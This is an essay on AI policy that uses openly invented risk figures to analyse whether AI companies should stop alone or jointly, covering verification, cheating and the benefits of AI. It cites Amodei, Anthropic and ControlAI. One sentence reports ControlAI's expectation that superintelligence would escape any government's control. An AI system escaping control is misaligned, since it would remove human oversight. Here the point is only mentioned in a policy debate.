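### Does a 10% risk mean that companies should stop?

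Whether AI companies should stop building AI depends on how the options compare, and a single probability doesn't measure how much safer the alternatives are. Many people nevertheless conclude that the companies should stop when they hear that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. These invented figures show why it matters who stops.

| What developers do | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| All continue | 10% |
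| One careful company stops alone | 12% |
| All stop | 4% |

If a careful company stops alone, the risk of extinction rises by 2 percentage points because less careful companies take the lead, but if all the companies stop together, it falls by 6. If the only goal is to avoid extinction, the careful company should urge everyone to stop and continue its own work until they agree. The same figures support both actions, so they are consistent even though they may look hypocritical.

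Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The comparison fits a company that mainly wants to win, because it would be tempted to continue after its rivals had stopped. It doesn't fit a company that cares only about avoiding extinction, which would join a stop that everyone else had joined if continuing alone carried a risk above 4%. That company would need only reliable proof that the others had stopped. Penalties would also be needed for a company that would cheat. Favaro and Clark called the incentive to continue quietly "enormous".

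The case against stopping alone is quite fragile. Suppose there is a chance *p* that the other companies would follow. The risk is then

(1 − p) × 12% + p × 4%

which is below 10% whenever *p* is more than 25%. The case also fails if the company is no more careful than its rivals, or if its presence makes the race faster. If stopping alone would cut the risk to 9%, it should stop whatever the others do. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", but argues that Anthropic more than makes up for this by pushing other companies towards safer practices. The people who signed the November statement against Anthropic evidently doubt that. They disagree with Amodei about a fact, namely what Anthropic's presence does to the total risk.

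Under other assumptions, a joint stop could be worse than continuing. If somebody carried on in secret, the least careful developer might take the lead, and the risk might be 15%. Stopping would then be the worse choice if the chance of cheating were above about 55%. This is a reason to work on verification before agreeing to stop, as Anthropic proposed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a stronger claim, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That is an argument against an American pause, but it doesn't settle whether the US should try to negotiate one with China.

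The benefits of AI also matter. A person who would accept 7 extra percentage points of extinction risk to get new medicines sooner should oppose even a perfectly enforced stop, since it would remove only 6. That is a lot of risk to accept, but a slowdown might offer most of the safety with much less delay. If a coordinated slowdown brought the risk to 5%, a complete stop would reduce it by only one more point, which would have to be worth the extra delay. With figures like these, Amodei's preference for pacing makes sense.

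Waiting to stop can also be reasonable, but only if governments can be relied on to stop in time. Suppose that stopping at the last safe moment is as good as stopping today, but there is a 50% chance that governments miss that moment and everyone continues. Waiting then carries a 7% risk, compared with 4% for stopping now. The dispute over Anthropic's "option" therefore depends largely on how likely people are to use it in time and how much they would gain in the meantime.

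Hubinger's figure can't go in the first row of the table unadjusted, because he estimated the overall chance of extinction, which presumably allows for governments stepping in. If he thought there was a 30% chance of a joint stop that cut the risk to 4%, an overall risk of 10% would imply a risk of about 12.6% if everyone continued. His figure was also a personal estimate, so it can't establish that Anthropic's own analysis supported a recommendation the company left out.

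### What the companies could still say

A company that accepted the invented figures should say, "Everyone should stop, and we would join them. We won't stop alone, because we think that would make things worse." If saying this made a joint stop 5 percentage points more likely, it would cut the risk of extinction by 0.3 percentage points, equivalent to about 24 million lives in a world of 8 billion people. The company might worry that it would lose influence in Washington, but that would justify silence only if the influence were worth more than those lives.

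Anthropic came fairly close to stating this in June, when it said it expected to pause if others verifiably did. Amodei's view is harder to tell. He gives three reasons against stopping or pausing: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He says that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't, "we would stop". If authoritarian states stopped too, only the first reason would no longer apply.

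In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. If Amodei thinks it would, he has left out a recommendation that his analysis supports, like an engineer who doesn't mention closing a bridge because she expects the owner to refuse. If he thinks it wouldn't, as Mowshowitz suspects, he has omitted nothing, and he disagrees with ControlAI about how dangerous AI is and how much would be lost by pausing. Amodei called a pause "undesirable" as well as "infeasible", which supports Mowshowitz's suspicion, though he may have meant only a pause under present conditions.

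Critics should be equally clear about whose analysis they are using. ControlAI wants a ban because it expects superintelligence to escape any government's control. If so, an AI company that asks only for an option to pause is asking for far too little. But ControlAI's analysis doesn't show that the company privately expects the same thing and is hiding it. Coxon's account of what executives say in private is better evidence of that, and named witnesses or internal documents would be stronger still.

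Governments need to know which assumption a company relies on, because each calls for a different response. If the company thinks cheating is the obstacle to a joint stop, governments can fund research on verification and start talking to China. If it continues because it thinks it is safer than its rivals, they can send evaluators to test that claim. If it thinks a pause would lead to too many deaths by delaying medicines, verification will not change its decision, and the public may want a say in whether the medicines are worth the risk.
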